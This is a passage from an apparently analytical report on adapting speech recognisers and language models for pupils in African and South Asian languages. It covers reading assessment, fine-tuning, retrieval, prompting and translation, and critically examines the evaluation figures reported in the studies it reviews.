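Chevtchenko, Navas and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Approach for Child Reading Assessment in the Xhosa Language*, tested single letters and words, the hardest kind of material. They collected 14,971 recordings of children in grades 1 to 4 in South African schools. Each recording has a child reading one of five isiXhosa letters or letter pairs (*d*, *v*, *n*, *hl* and *ng*) or one of five words, such as *molo* ("hello"). Three fluent speakers marked each recording right or wrong.

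The researchers fine-tuned three speech models to judge whether the child had read an item correctly. The best version of each was right 87% to 92% of the time. This task is much easier than transcription, since guessing would be right half the time, but it is what a reading test requires.

Those figures overstate the models' accuracy for two reasons. The researchers left out the 15% of recordings on which the three speakers disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to judge. They also asked an expert in early reading tests to check a sample of the remaining labels, and the expert agreed with only 85%. If a model's errors are unrelated to errors in the labels, a model that matches the labels 92% of the time would agree with the expert about 79% of the time.

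Half of the test recordings were wrong readings, whereas most children in a class may read an easy letter correctly. If 90 of 100 children do, and the model misjudges 8% of both right and wrong readings, it would flag about nine of the ten children who misread the letter, along with about seven who read it correctly. A teacher could use that list to decide whom to listen to again, but it would be a poor basis for a grade.

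For comparison, the researchers also tested ordinary transcription by running a Meta recogniser that covers 1,162 languages, including isiXhosa, on recordings that the speakers had marked as right. The paper reports that the transcript matched the expected item 6.91% of the time, but its figures for the ten items add up to 801 matches in 6,733 recordings, or 11.9%. Either way, the recogniser was too inaccurate for this test. It matched 23% of the words but only 1% of the letters, and wrote *hl* correctly once in 423 attempts.

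### Other children's speech in Africa and South Asia

Results for connected reading in African languages are still scarce. For *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara*, Dembele, Diarra and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 children in Mali reading textbooks in Bambara, the country's most widely spoken language. A recogniser already adapted to Bambara had a WER of 42% on children and books that were not in its training data. Fine-tuning it on the other children's recordings reduced this to 22%. That is a large improvement, but if a child misreads five words in 100 and the recogniser gets 22 wrong, most of the reading errors it reports will be recognition mistakes, not the child's.

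Dembele and colleagues identify children under 10 as the main remaining difficulty, with a WER of 29 after fine-tuning. Recognisers generally do worse on younger voices, but this result is weak evidence of that because the project recorded no one younger than nine and the test included only 11 children. The 93 utterances from children under 10 probably came from only one or two of them.

Even experts can disagree about the right result when they assess younger children. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) describes a system that scores stories told by four- and five-year-olds, to help preschool teachers find those who need support. When a speech therapist reassessed the children, accuracy was 80% in Afrikaans and 70% in isiXhosa. Some of a system's apparent errors on this task would therefore be scores on which experts also disagree.

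In South Asia, recognisers for the largest languages are better, but most published results are for general speech rather than children's. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compares four recent systems, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and reports a WER of about 14 in Hindi and between 27 and 33 in Kannada. Some of the measured error comes from spelling, because many words in Indian languages have more than one acceptable form. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026), experienced transcribers corrected a recogniser's output in 22 languages. The corrected versions differed from the original human transcripts by an average WER of 20.4, largely because the transcribers had left valid alternative spellings unchanged. A reading test that accepts only the textbook's spelling could therefore mark a child wrong for a word they read correctly.

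Recordings of children are missing for many languages. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Low-Resource Sinhala* (2026) lists a collection of children's speech among the resources researchers still need to build. *Automated evaluation of children's speech fluency for low-resource languages* (2025) covers Tamil, but its pupils were in Singapore, a high-income country.

Schools are adopting automated reading tests. EdTech Hub (2026) reports that by March 2025 a tool from Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, had assessed children's reading 3.6 million times in 33,000 schools in Gujarat. Pratham, another Indian non-profit, trained its Hindi reading tool PadhAI on children's voices. IDinsight's *Can AI strengthen foundational learning in African classrooms?* describes a demonstration of PadhAI and reports that it sorts words into those a child reads correctly, misreads or misses with 95% accuracy.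 If that figure is the share of words sorted correctly, a tool that marked every word as correct would also score 95% for a child who reads 95 words in 100 correctly.

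## Correcting the gap by further training

Further training changes a model's parameters, so the improvements last, even when the model runs on a phone with no internet connection. But the training needs text or speech like the pupils' own, and the shortage of such material helped cause the gap. It can also damage abilities the model already had.

### Collecting text and speech

A pilot in Malawi is trying to make up the shortage for Chichewa, which has more than 20 million speakers but is almost absent from the digital world. *Join Us for an Innovative Discussion on AI and Language Access* (2025), a notice from the Malawi University of Business and Applied Sciences, describes the pilot as a World Bank project, supported by the Gates Foundation, to build a digital library of Chichewa for training AI models. The project is working with publishers, media houses and the National Statistical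 Office, and the World Bank has proposed hosting the results on its own data platform.

By June 2026 the project had about 7,000 hours of Chichewa radio, according to The Nation's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project*. At 100 words a minute, that would be 42 million words if it contained no music and someone transcribed it all. Radio is mostly adult speech, so it would help less with young pupils' voices. The project also has priorities other than schools. ITWeb Africa's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models* lists farming advice, health care and financial services.

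Larger collections exist elsewhere. Egypt Independent reports that African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours in 18 languages of South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria over two years. That averages 500 hours per language. The project's main funder is the Gates Foundation, and Nanyang Technological University (2025) names Meta as another. According to an opinion piece in International Policy Digest, India's Bhashini programme reportedly spent $6–7 million on datasets in 22 languages. That is about $300,000 per language.

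Much of this work never reaches the general models. The Center for Global Development argues that organisations typically collect language data for their own use, and that even when they share it, they have not checked it well enough for foundation-model developers to include it. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) describes an attempt to change this by sixty organisations, including the World Bank, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. They want 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The text they signed, Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for open datasets and benchmarks, and for model developers to use them. It sets no spending targets, and the signatories have yet to work out how to govern the effort.

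### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes a model's pretraining with much of the text in a new language. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers. The model can learn word forms, spelling and grammar, as well as any facts in the text, so it could learn about Malawi as well as Chichewa from Malawian newspapers.

Continued pretraining needs a lot of text, which rules it out for many languages. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange set out to adapt Alibaba's Qwen3 models to Wolof, which has 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. They could collect only 13 million tokens of raw Wolof, or about 80 novels' worth at two tokens per word. They tried continued pretraining on this text and found that it was not enough.

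The main danger of further training is forgetting. Each update adjusts the parameters only to predict the new text better, so it can make the model worse at English or arithmetic. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in data similar to what the model was trained on before.

*AFRILANGTUTOR* includes a possible example of such damage. It tested AfriqueLLM, a family of models with continued pretraining on African languages, as tutors for English speakers learning those languages. An AI judge gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-based version an average score of 32.3%, compared with 59.9% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between AfriqueLLM's training data and a task conducted largely in English. But the adapted 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 39 points below the ordinary Llama 3 8B on coherence and only 8 points below it on linguistic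 and cultural accuracy. This suggests that the adapted models were bad at holding a conversation, regardless of what they had learned about the languages.

### Instruction tuning in Wolof

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. It needs far less text than pretraining and teaches a model to follow requests in the right language and format. Lecorvé and colleagues used 446,000 examples containing 109 million tokens. At least 72% of those tokens came from existing instructions and dialogues that Google Translate had translated into Wolof. Two native speakers rated 50 translated sentences at 4.6 out of 5 for meaning and 4.8 for the quality of the Wolof.

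For some model sizes the team also used preference training (almost entirely in English), or averaged the adapted parameters with the original ones to limit forgetting. One recipe gave the original a weight of 0.4 and the adapted model 0.6. The table shows scores before and after adaptation, on a scale where 0 is random output and 1 is perfect:

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Understanding Wolof | Writing Wolof | Following instructions | Calling tools |
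|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 0.10 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 0.07 → 0.33 | −0.03 → 0.28 | 0.63 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.46 |
| 4 billion | 0.07 → 0.30 | −0.02 → 0.27 | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.68 → 0.37 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.04 → 0.22 | −0.04 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.61 → 0.24 |
| 0.6 billion | 0.06 → 0.12 | 0.03 → 0.17 | 0.38 → 0.13 | 0.53 → 0.23 |

The original models had almost no ability in Wolof, and the larger adapted ones came close to commercial models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.45 for understanding and 0.35 for writing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.31 and 0.27. In a blind comparison, twelve Wolof speakers rated the adapted 8-billion-parameter model's Wolof about as highly as Gemini's, though they liked Gemini's answers slightly better overall.

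The last two columns show what the models lost. Tool calling (asking another program to look something up, for example) got much worse at every size, although the training data included 44,000 English examples meant to preserve it. The adapted models call tools when they don't need to, so a school tutor built on one would search its textbook unnecessarily. The smallest models lost the most, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model also got worse at understanding English (its score fell from 0.33 to 0.26).

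None of the 63 tasks involved tutoring or marking, because Orange built the models for customer service. Translated instructions also keep much of their original content. A question about American tax law translated into Wolof teaches a model some Wolof but nothing about Senegal. This may be one reason the two models adapted to Nigerian languages still lacked facts about Nigeria.

### Tutoring data from dictionaries

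*AFRILANGTUTOR* started from dictionaries, which exist for about three-quarters of the world's languages. The researchers collected about 195,000 entries in ten African languages, had native speakers check them, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn them into conversations between a learner and a tutor. They also made pairs of answers for preference training, with Gemini generating the good answer and a small model the bad one. The reported total of 78,900 training examples includes the 10,143 in the test set.

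Training on the conversations and then on the pairs raised the AI judge's average rating of Llama 3 8B's tutoring from 58.5% to 69.9%, or about 0.8 points on the judge's seven-point scale. Gemma 3 12B's rating rose less, from 59.9% to 65.9%, even though its overlap with Gemini's wording increased about twice as much as Llama's (9.1 points against 4.5).

The effect of preference training without the conversations varied with the small model used to generate the bad answers. Llama's overlap score fell from 25.5 to 21.3 with one model and rose from 25.5 to 29.6 with another.

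These tutors explain African languages in English to beginners. They might suit an English-speaking pupil in Johannesburg who is learning Zulu, but the study gives no evidence about teaching a Zulu-speaking child to read.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of parameters W, the corrected matrix is:

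W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The rank, r, is a small number that limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets the correction's strength.

One of the matrices in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 parameters. With a rank of 16, LoRA's matrices A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 parameters each. Their total of 131,072 is 0.78% of the original. A common variant, QLoRA, also compresses the fixed parameters to 4 bits each, so one or two good gaming graphics cards can be enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

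A few hundred or thousand examples can be enough to teach a model a format, a marking scale or the terms in a textbook. The original parameters don't change, so a developer can remove the correction and get the old model back exactly. But while the correction is in use, it can make the model worse at other things.

LoRA may be too limited for adding a whole language, so Lecorvé and colleagues chose full fine-tuning for Wolof. *AFRILANGTUTOR* compared the two methods on Llama and found only a small difference in overlap (28.9 for full fine-tuning, 28.5 for LoRA), but its tutor models mostly had to write in English.

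### Physics in Bengali

Jahin, Sajid and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsMate*, used LoRA to teach small models the physics syllabus for grades 9 and 10 in Bangladesh. A language model extracted 811 units of knowledge from the official textbook, and the researchers built 1,834 questions and answers in Bengali (also called Bangla) from them. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 1,374 of these and tested them on 275 others, without access to the book. Two commercial models took the same test with no extra training:

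| Model | Judged correct (%) | Word overlap with textbook-based answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 → 5.5 | 0.216 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10.5 → 25.5 | 0.227 → 0.299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.6 → 50.9 | 0.252 → 0.350 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.9 | 0.267 |

Jahin and colleagues stress that the adapted 4-billion-parameter model beats "frontier" cloud models on overlap with the textbook-based answers, but the two cloud models are small, cheap and no longer new. More importantly, the overlap scores depend far more on imitating those answers than on correct physics. The adapted 0.6-billion-parameter model gets about 19 answers in 20 wrong, yet it scores higher on overlap than Gemini, which gets five in six right. BERTScore, which is supposed to compare meanings, also puts the adapted model ahead (0.750 against 0.733).

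One question asks about the image of an object between a convex lens and its focus. Suppose the English reference answer is "The image is virtual, upright and larger than the object". A pupil who writes "real" instead of "virtual" gets the physics wrong but matches nine of the reference's ten words, for an F1 of 0.90. The correct answer "Since the object is inside the focal length, you see a magnified, upright, virtual image" scores only 0.56.

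Textbook wording has some value when the answer is right, since pupils may need the official terms in an examination. The paper's breakdown by type of knowledge has the same weakness. Overlap nearly doubled for questions about physical quantities and barely rose for those about loosely defined entities, but a rise in overlap shows that the model learned the book's phrasing, not necessarily the physics.

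The share judged correct is the better measure, but it has problems too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged all the answers, including its own, and nobody checked its judgements against a teacher's. With more than two questions per unit of knowledge, some test questions probably drew on the same passages as training questions. The 160-token limit on answers may also have cut off some longer answers from untrained models. The largest model's 23-point gain is still too big to dismiss, but a pupil using that model alone would get a wrong answer about half the time. Jahin and colleagues recommend that a teacher review its output.

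### Textbook questions and marking in Bangla

In *NCTB-QA*, Eyasir, Ahmed and Ibrahim (2026) built a much larger set of 87,805 question-and-answer pairs from 50 Bangladeshi textbooks for grades 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions. The model being tested receives a passage and a question, and must either copy the answer from the passage or leave it blank, which is correct for about 43% of the questions.

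Fine-tuning three older models pretrained in English raised the F1 score from 0.150 to 0.620 for BERT, from 0.406 to 0.550 for ELECTRA, and from 0.428 to 0.469 for RoBERTa. A program that never answered any question would score about 0.43, so BERT's gain, which the paper describes as a 313% improvement, started from far below that level. RoBERTa may have reached its "strong" starting score just by leaving nearly every answer blank.

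Eyasir and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models scored between 0.82 and 0.98 on the unanswerable questions. Given their overall scores, BERT must have averaged between 0.35 and 0.47 on the answerable questions, and RoBERTa between 0.08 and 0.20. These models are far weaker than current ones, and the study included none pretrained in Bangla, so the dataset is more useful than the results.

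A marker has a narrower job. Farzana, Joarder and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla*, used QLoRA to train Qwen3 8B to give a score from 0 to 10 and a short comment, based on the question, a reference answer and the pupil's answer. About two-thirds of the question-and-answer pairs were in Bangla and the rest in English. The researchers then had 20 schoolteachers mark 259 held-out answers, one teacher to each answer. These are some of the results:

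| Marker | Rank correlation with teachers | Average difference from teachers (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.904 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 0.936 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.919 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.910 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.902 | 1.11 |

One version of Gemini, not pupils, wrote all of these answers, about 490,000 in total and four to each question. Another version marked them to provide the training scores. The instructions asked for one nearly perfect answer, one partly correct, one plausible but wrong, and one "completely off-topic or nonsense". For example, the off-topic answer to a question about what a computer mainly does was that it uses electricity. Answers this different are easy to rank, so every marker's correlation is probably higher than it would be for a real class.

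Comparison with real teachers' marks shows that training brought the model closer to how teachers use the scale. Most of the improvement was in the size of the differences rather than the ranking. The larger models were given no marked examples to show them the scale, and a few examples might have closed much of the gap.

The training may also have created a new domain shift. The marker was trained on answers that Gemini generated in the role of a Bangladeshi pupil, but it will mark answers from actual pupils, who misspell words, mix dialects and run out of time. The system can read handwriting, but the teachers' test did not measure how reading errors affect the marks. Farzana and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may introduce artefacts and plan to collect more teacher-marked answers.

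### Who owns the data

The two Bangladeshi textbook projects disagree about what they were allowed to use. Jahin and colleagues describe the national physics book as copyrighted and say that any release of their questions must follow the textbook board's licence. Eyasir and colleagues downloaded 50 of the same board's books from its website and thank it for "open educational resources". They write in one place that they release the dataset publicly, and in another that it is not publicly available because they are still using it. A developer who wanted to build a product on either dataset would need to ask the board.

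Orange is releasing its Wolof models for free, but only for non-commercial use, so a company selling a tutoring app to Senegalese schools could not simply adopt them.

Fully open licences avoid that problem, but they let a large foreign company profit from recordings without owing the speakers anything. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) Solution* presents a licence for African language data that is meant to give communities recognition, ownership and a share of the benefits. Data collectors at Maseno University in Kenya are using it for Dholuo. Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* describes a structure that gives communities in Malawi control over their voice data for emergency reporting. The World Bank's Chichewa project, which uses the name "data trust", is assembling licensed material. Its organisers say the questions they have to settle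 include intellectual property and national stewardship.

The September 2026 commitment promises both open data and local ownership, which can conflict. If a licence requires payment or approval for each use, the makers of general models may leave the data out, and their models will stay weak in that language. A licence with no such conditions leaves the community with little to bargain with. Recordings of children also raise the questions of who can consent for them and whether a family can withdraw a child's recording after developers have trained a model on it.

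### Adapting a small model or waiting for a larger one

The best evidence for adapting small models comes from Wolof. The adapted 4-billion-parameter model understood Wolof far better than the unadapted 14-billion-parameter model, and it needs less than a third of the memory. A school or ministry can run such a model itself, without paying for each question or sending pupils' work abroad. Lecorvé and colleagues say the law can restrict access to powerful cloud services in Senegal.

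In Bengali physics, by contrast, a general model did better than the adapted ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 83% of the questions correctly without being trained on the Bangladeshi syllabus, while the best adapted model answered 51%. A school with a reliable internet connection would have been much better off with the general model, and newer general models probably do better still. The results from the Bangla marking model suggest that a small model can beat larger ones at a narrow task with a fixed scale, but they need repeating with real pupils' answers.

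Adapted models also go out of date. When a better base model appears, the developer has to repeat the adaptation and testing or keep using an outdated model. UlangiziAI, a Chichewa-language farm-advice service in Malawi, instead switches to newer open models as they improve, according to NVIDIA, which sells the chips that such models run on.

Waiting for better models also has a drawback, because pupils are in school now. Improvements in large models do not help a classroom that can only run a small one, and small models still capture little of how Kiswahili works. General models may not improve much in Chichewa unless someone collects Chichewa data.

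For a ministry with a limited budget, classroom data are a safer investment than any one adapted model. A few thousand real student answers marked by teachers, or recordings of children reading, could train a small model this year and its replacement next year. The ministry could also keep some of the data out of training and use them to test whether a general model has become good enough to make the adapted one unnecessary.

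## Correcting the gap with textbooks, prompts and translation

A school that cannot train a model can still give it pages from the textbook, add instructions about the country and grade, or translate the pupil's question into English. These methods are cheap, and the school can keep using them when it switches to a newer model.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval means finding relevant passages, for example in a textbook, and giving them to the model with the question. In *Gurukul AI*, Narang, Gosai and Singh (2026) describe a typical system for Indian pupils in classes 9 to 12. It uses the textbooks of the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which most Indian schools follow.

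Software extracts the text from the books' PDF files and splits it into passages of about 4,000 characters, ending at paragraph breaks where possible. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. These lists form the index. When a pupil asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, and the system picks the five passages whose lists are closest. It puts those passages and the question into a prompt, and a language model (here an 8-billion-parameter Llama) writes the answer.

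When Narang and colleagues removed retrieval, the answers' similarity in meaning to the reference answers fell by 13%, and their word overlap fell by 6% to 8%. The losses may be small because the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on thousands of questions and answers about the same books.

### Where each step fails

Extraction can fail before any search begins. Many Nepali documents use older fonts, such as Preeti, that store each Nepali character as an English letter or symbol. *Optimizing Nepali PDF Extraction* (2024) explains that ordinary software extracts those English characters, so the word for Nepal comes out as "g]kfn" and a search for the correctly encoded word won't find it. Optical character recognition (OCR), which reads the page as an image, avoids this problem and works on scanned books, but it is slower and makes other mistakes.

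Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval or Representation?*, measured how much these mistakes matter by keeping the search method fixed and changing only how software transcribed and prepared the pages. In 15 mostly European languages, better preparation raised the share of questions for which the right page ranked in the top five results by up to 8.9 percentage points on average. On pages with many figures, adding descriptions of the figures raised it by up to 31.1 points. Science textbooks rely heavily on figures, and a pupil may simply ask what "Fig. 8.1" shows. *Dynamic Learning Solutions* (2026) describes a system that links such references in NCERT books to the text about each figure.

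Splitting a textbook into passages can separate a paragraph from the heading that explains it. A passage that begins "This process needs sunlight" is hard to find if the word "photosynthesis" appears only in the previous passage. In *BengaliMCQ*, Surzo, Kabir and colleagues (2026) kept track of how the parts of Bengali textbooks fit together, and found relevant passages more reliably than standard methods did.

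Search also works less well in many African languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gave search programs a health document and a claim about it, then scored how highly they ranked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim (1 is perfect). The best embedding model for African languages scored 0.74 in English but averaged 0.41 across ten African languages, from 0.29 in Yoruba to 0.53 in Swahili. Moving from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion-parameter model in one family raised the African average only from 0.34 to 0.37.

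Translation may partly explain that gap. The health documents and claims were translated from English separately, so a claim and its evidence could use different words for the same thing. On news and cultural articles originally written in African languages, the average was 0.52, and simple word matching did slightly better (0.54). But pupils also use different words from their textbooks, so the health results may better reflect classroom use.

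A textbook may also be in a different language from the question. Azime and colleagues report that scores fell by roughly 50% to 70% when a search had to find the matching documents in all eleven languages. This test is severe, since a program that always ranked the Hausa version first for a Hausa question, but found no others, would lose about 78% of its score. The reported drop therefore doesn't show how often a Hausa question would find the right page of an English textbook.

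Many pupils mix languages within a question. An Indian pupil might ask what sunlight does in photosynthesis by typing "Photosynthesis mein sunlight ka role kya hai?", which is Hindi in Latin letters with three English words. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had people rewrite English search questions in a mixture of English and Chinese, leaving the documents in English. On a set of debate questions, the score fell from 60 to 38 for word matching and from 76 to 69 for a strong multilingual embedding model. They did not test any Indian or African language.

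Even if the search succeeds, the model may misread the question. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested 17 models on instructions that mixed English with Indian languages in Latin letters. Accuracy fell steadily as the mixing increased, and larger models did not solve the problem.

The model may also fail to use the text it is given. Azime and colleagues found that highlighting the relevant evidence often did little to improve models' judgements of a claim, and they suggest that models rely on what they learned in training. However, the models had the full document with or without the highlighting, so the test shows only that pointing to the right sentences added little.

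### Indian textbook questions with and without the chapter

*Pustak AI* (Sharma, Naik and colleagues, 2025) tested only the answering step. It used 739 exercise questions from NCERT English and science books for grades 6 to 8, and gave each model the correct chapter without its figures and tables. The results therefore show how well models use a textbook when the search always finds the right chapter.

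They tried several kinds of prompt. Some included examples of questions with answers, some told the model to reason step by step, and some used instructions written by Claude. Claude's instructions plus an example of each question type worked best for most models. These are the F1 scores (word overlap with the reference answer) for two small models:

| Model and subject | Without chapter | With chapter | Best prompt with chapter |
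|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 0.26 | 0.40 | Claude's instructions and examples |
| Llama 3.2 3B, science | 0.27 | 0.41 | Claude's instructions and examples |
| Nemotron-mini 4B, English | 0.24 | 0.36 | Claude's instructions |
| Nemotron-mini 4B, science | 0.25 | 0.37 | Claude's instructions and examples |

With the textbook chapter, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.45 in English and 0.46 in science. Without it, Llama 4 Scout, the best of the five models, scored 0.32 in English and 0.47 in science, about the same science score as DeepSeek with the chapter. A large model has probably already learned most of the science taught in these grades, and a small model has more to gain from the textbook.

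Sharma and colleagues also report that step-by-step prompts led models to add details that were not in the chapter. Their evidence is a "faithfulness" score, the share of an answer's words that also appear in the chapter. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.53 with step-by-step prompts, compared with about 0.85 to 0.87 with the best prompts. But the score can fall even when everything in the answer is true. If a 20-word answer uses only words from the chapter and the model adds 18 words of reasoning that do not appear there, the score falls from 1 to 20/38, or 0.53. A false answer made up of the chapter's words would score 1. The result is a reason to check step-by-step answers against the book, but it does not show how many of the added details were wrong.

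### Whether the SQuAD comparison isolates the curriculum

To show that curriculum questions are a distinct challenge, Sharma and colleagues compared them with SQuAD, a well-known public dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.894 on SQuAD but 0.395 on the NCERT questions when it was not given the chapters. The researchers attribute the difference to phrasing, stories and vocabulary that are rare in the model's training data.

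Several other differences could produce the same gap. The researchers acknowledge that SQuAD may have been in the training data. Its answers are usually a few words copied from a passage, while answers in NCERT science are often 10 to 40 words long and can be phrased in many ways. Even when given the chapter, DeepSeek's F1 stayed below 0.5, so much of the gap probably comes from how the test scores long answers. On a measure of similarity in meaning, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.92 on SQuAD and 0.88 on NCERT science.

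The English questions make the comparison even harder. One asks what Patrick thought his cat was playing with, which no one in any country could answer without the story. It is also unclear whether the model was given SQuAD's passages. If it was, the comparison is between an open-book test and a closed-book one. If it was not, 0.894 is so high that memorisation is a likely explanation.

The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of curriculum shift. A better test would add exercises from an American textbook for the same grades, with answers of similar length, and give the model both sets with and without the relevant chapters. If removing the chapters reduced the model's performance more on the Indian questions, the curriculum would be a plausible reason for the difference.

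### Naming the country and giving local examples

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt, such as "The pupil is in grade 5 in Ghana and uses the national syllabus." This can clarify an ambiguous question, like the one about the seasons.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, measured how naming a country changes the values that models express. Eight models answered questions from an international survey, including some about work, family and national pride, first with no country named and then with each of six countries named. The researchers compared the answers with real survey results on six scales. Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to the real results overall, but Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away.

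Telling the models to answer for India reduced their total distance from Indian answers by 22.3%, from about 27 points per scale to 21. That made them about as close to Indian answers as models given no country were to American ones. However, the distance grew by 3.5% for Iran and 13.6% for France, and every model told to answer for France came out closer to the United States. The survey is not about teaching, so these figures do not show whether a lesson written "for India" would suit an Indian class.

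Marked examples from local pupils can show a model the expected format and standard, and they helped GPT-4 slightly in the Ghana marking study. Examples can help much more when a model has not learned to follow instructions. In *AfrIFact*, three examples raised the accuracy of AfriqueQwen-14B, a model with extra pretraining on African languages, from 34% to 77% on a task with three possible labels. Its original score was close to guessing, and the examples probably taught it how to respond rather than any new facts.

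### Translating through English

A system can translate a pupil's question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. A mistake at any step can make the final answer wrong. If each translation preserves 90% of right answers, the two together preserve 81%.

Translation pays off when

accuracy in English × share preserved > accuracy in the pupil's language

On the British and American statistics questions in *NaijaFacts*, models averaged 50% in English and 27% in Yoruba, so translating between Yoruba and English would help if it preserved more than 54% of the right English answers. On the Nigerian statistics questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 28% in English and 24% in Yoruba, so translation would have to preserve more than 86%. If it preserved 81%, it would help the average model on the British and American questions and slightly hurt Claude on the Nigerian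 ones.

Tests of translation fit this pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) found that machine translation into English raised a Llama model's accuracy on Romanian claims from 18% to 51%, still far below its 80% in English. A Qwen model, which started out better at Romanian, rose only from 34% to 43%. *BYOL* (2026) reports gains of 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for GPT-5 on general-knowledge questions in Inuktitut, a low-resource language of northern Canada. In these tests the model only had to choose a label or an option, so its answer did not need to be translated back. An explanation for a pupil would.

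*No One Fits All* (2026) found that translation helped most in low-resource languages, even though translations were worst there, because the models were even worse at answering directly in those languages. However, for school maths problems in low-resource languages, *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) attributes 77% of the wrong answers models reached by reasoning in English to translation mistakes, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. The paper used GPT-4o-mini to judge which mistakes were to blame, so the exact shares are uncertain.

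Translation can also interfere with retrieval. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) found that translating only the question was not enough when the accompanying passage stayed in another language. A school with a Kiswahili textbook should therefore test translating both the question and the textbook passage, or neither.

Translation also works poorly for lessons about the pupil's own language, such as those on Kiswahili letter-sounds. It can replace the textbook's terms with different ones, as with the Sinhala word for plasmolysis.

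### Translation models that work offline

Until recently, good translation into African languages usually required a large model or an internet connection. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM*, Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) present small translation models for 19 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Chichewa. They translated large amounts of text with Meta's NLLB model, kept the translations that scored well on automatic quality checks, and fine-tuned small Qwen models on them. According to *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026), the models can run on phones and laptops without a connection.

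The table shows scores from an automatic measure of translation quality designed for African languages, where higher is better:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TranslatePsy-AfriSLM, largest | 4 | 0.639 |
| TranslatePsy-AfriSLM, smallest | 0.8 | 0.622 |
| NLLB | 3.3 | 0.618 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 | 0.572 |
| TranslateGemma | 27 | 0.568 |

The smallest model has a quarter as many parameters as the model that produced its training data, but matches its performance. Gritta and colleagues call the larger systems "frontier" models, but all of them are open-weight, and the comparison includes no commercial model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The scoring measure was also used to help select the training data. This is unlikely to have seriously distorted the results, because measures not used in the selection ranked the models in nearly the same order.

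A highly ranked model may still translate too poorly for a lesson. Gritta and colleagues say that translation quality is still below that for European and Asian languages, and that experts still need to check the translations. The models may also favour standard written forms over regional dialects. The tests used general sentences, so developers should check how the models handle school vocabulary.

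Large models can struggle with these languages too. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored texts after models had translated them through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on high-resource languages but 75.4 on sequences of African and South American languages, where the next best model scored 43.7.

### An offline tutor in Uganda

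Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First LLM Architecture for Adaptive Learning in Low-Connectivity Environments*, built a tutor at Soroti University in Uganda that needs no internet connection after installation. It runs on ordinary Windows computers without a graphics card. The program checks the computer's memory and chooses one of three compressed models:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Memory needed (GB) | Intended use |
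|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 2 to 3 | Simple questions |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 4 to 6 | Secondary-school explanations |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 to 12 | Advanced and technical subjects |

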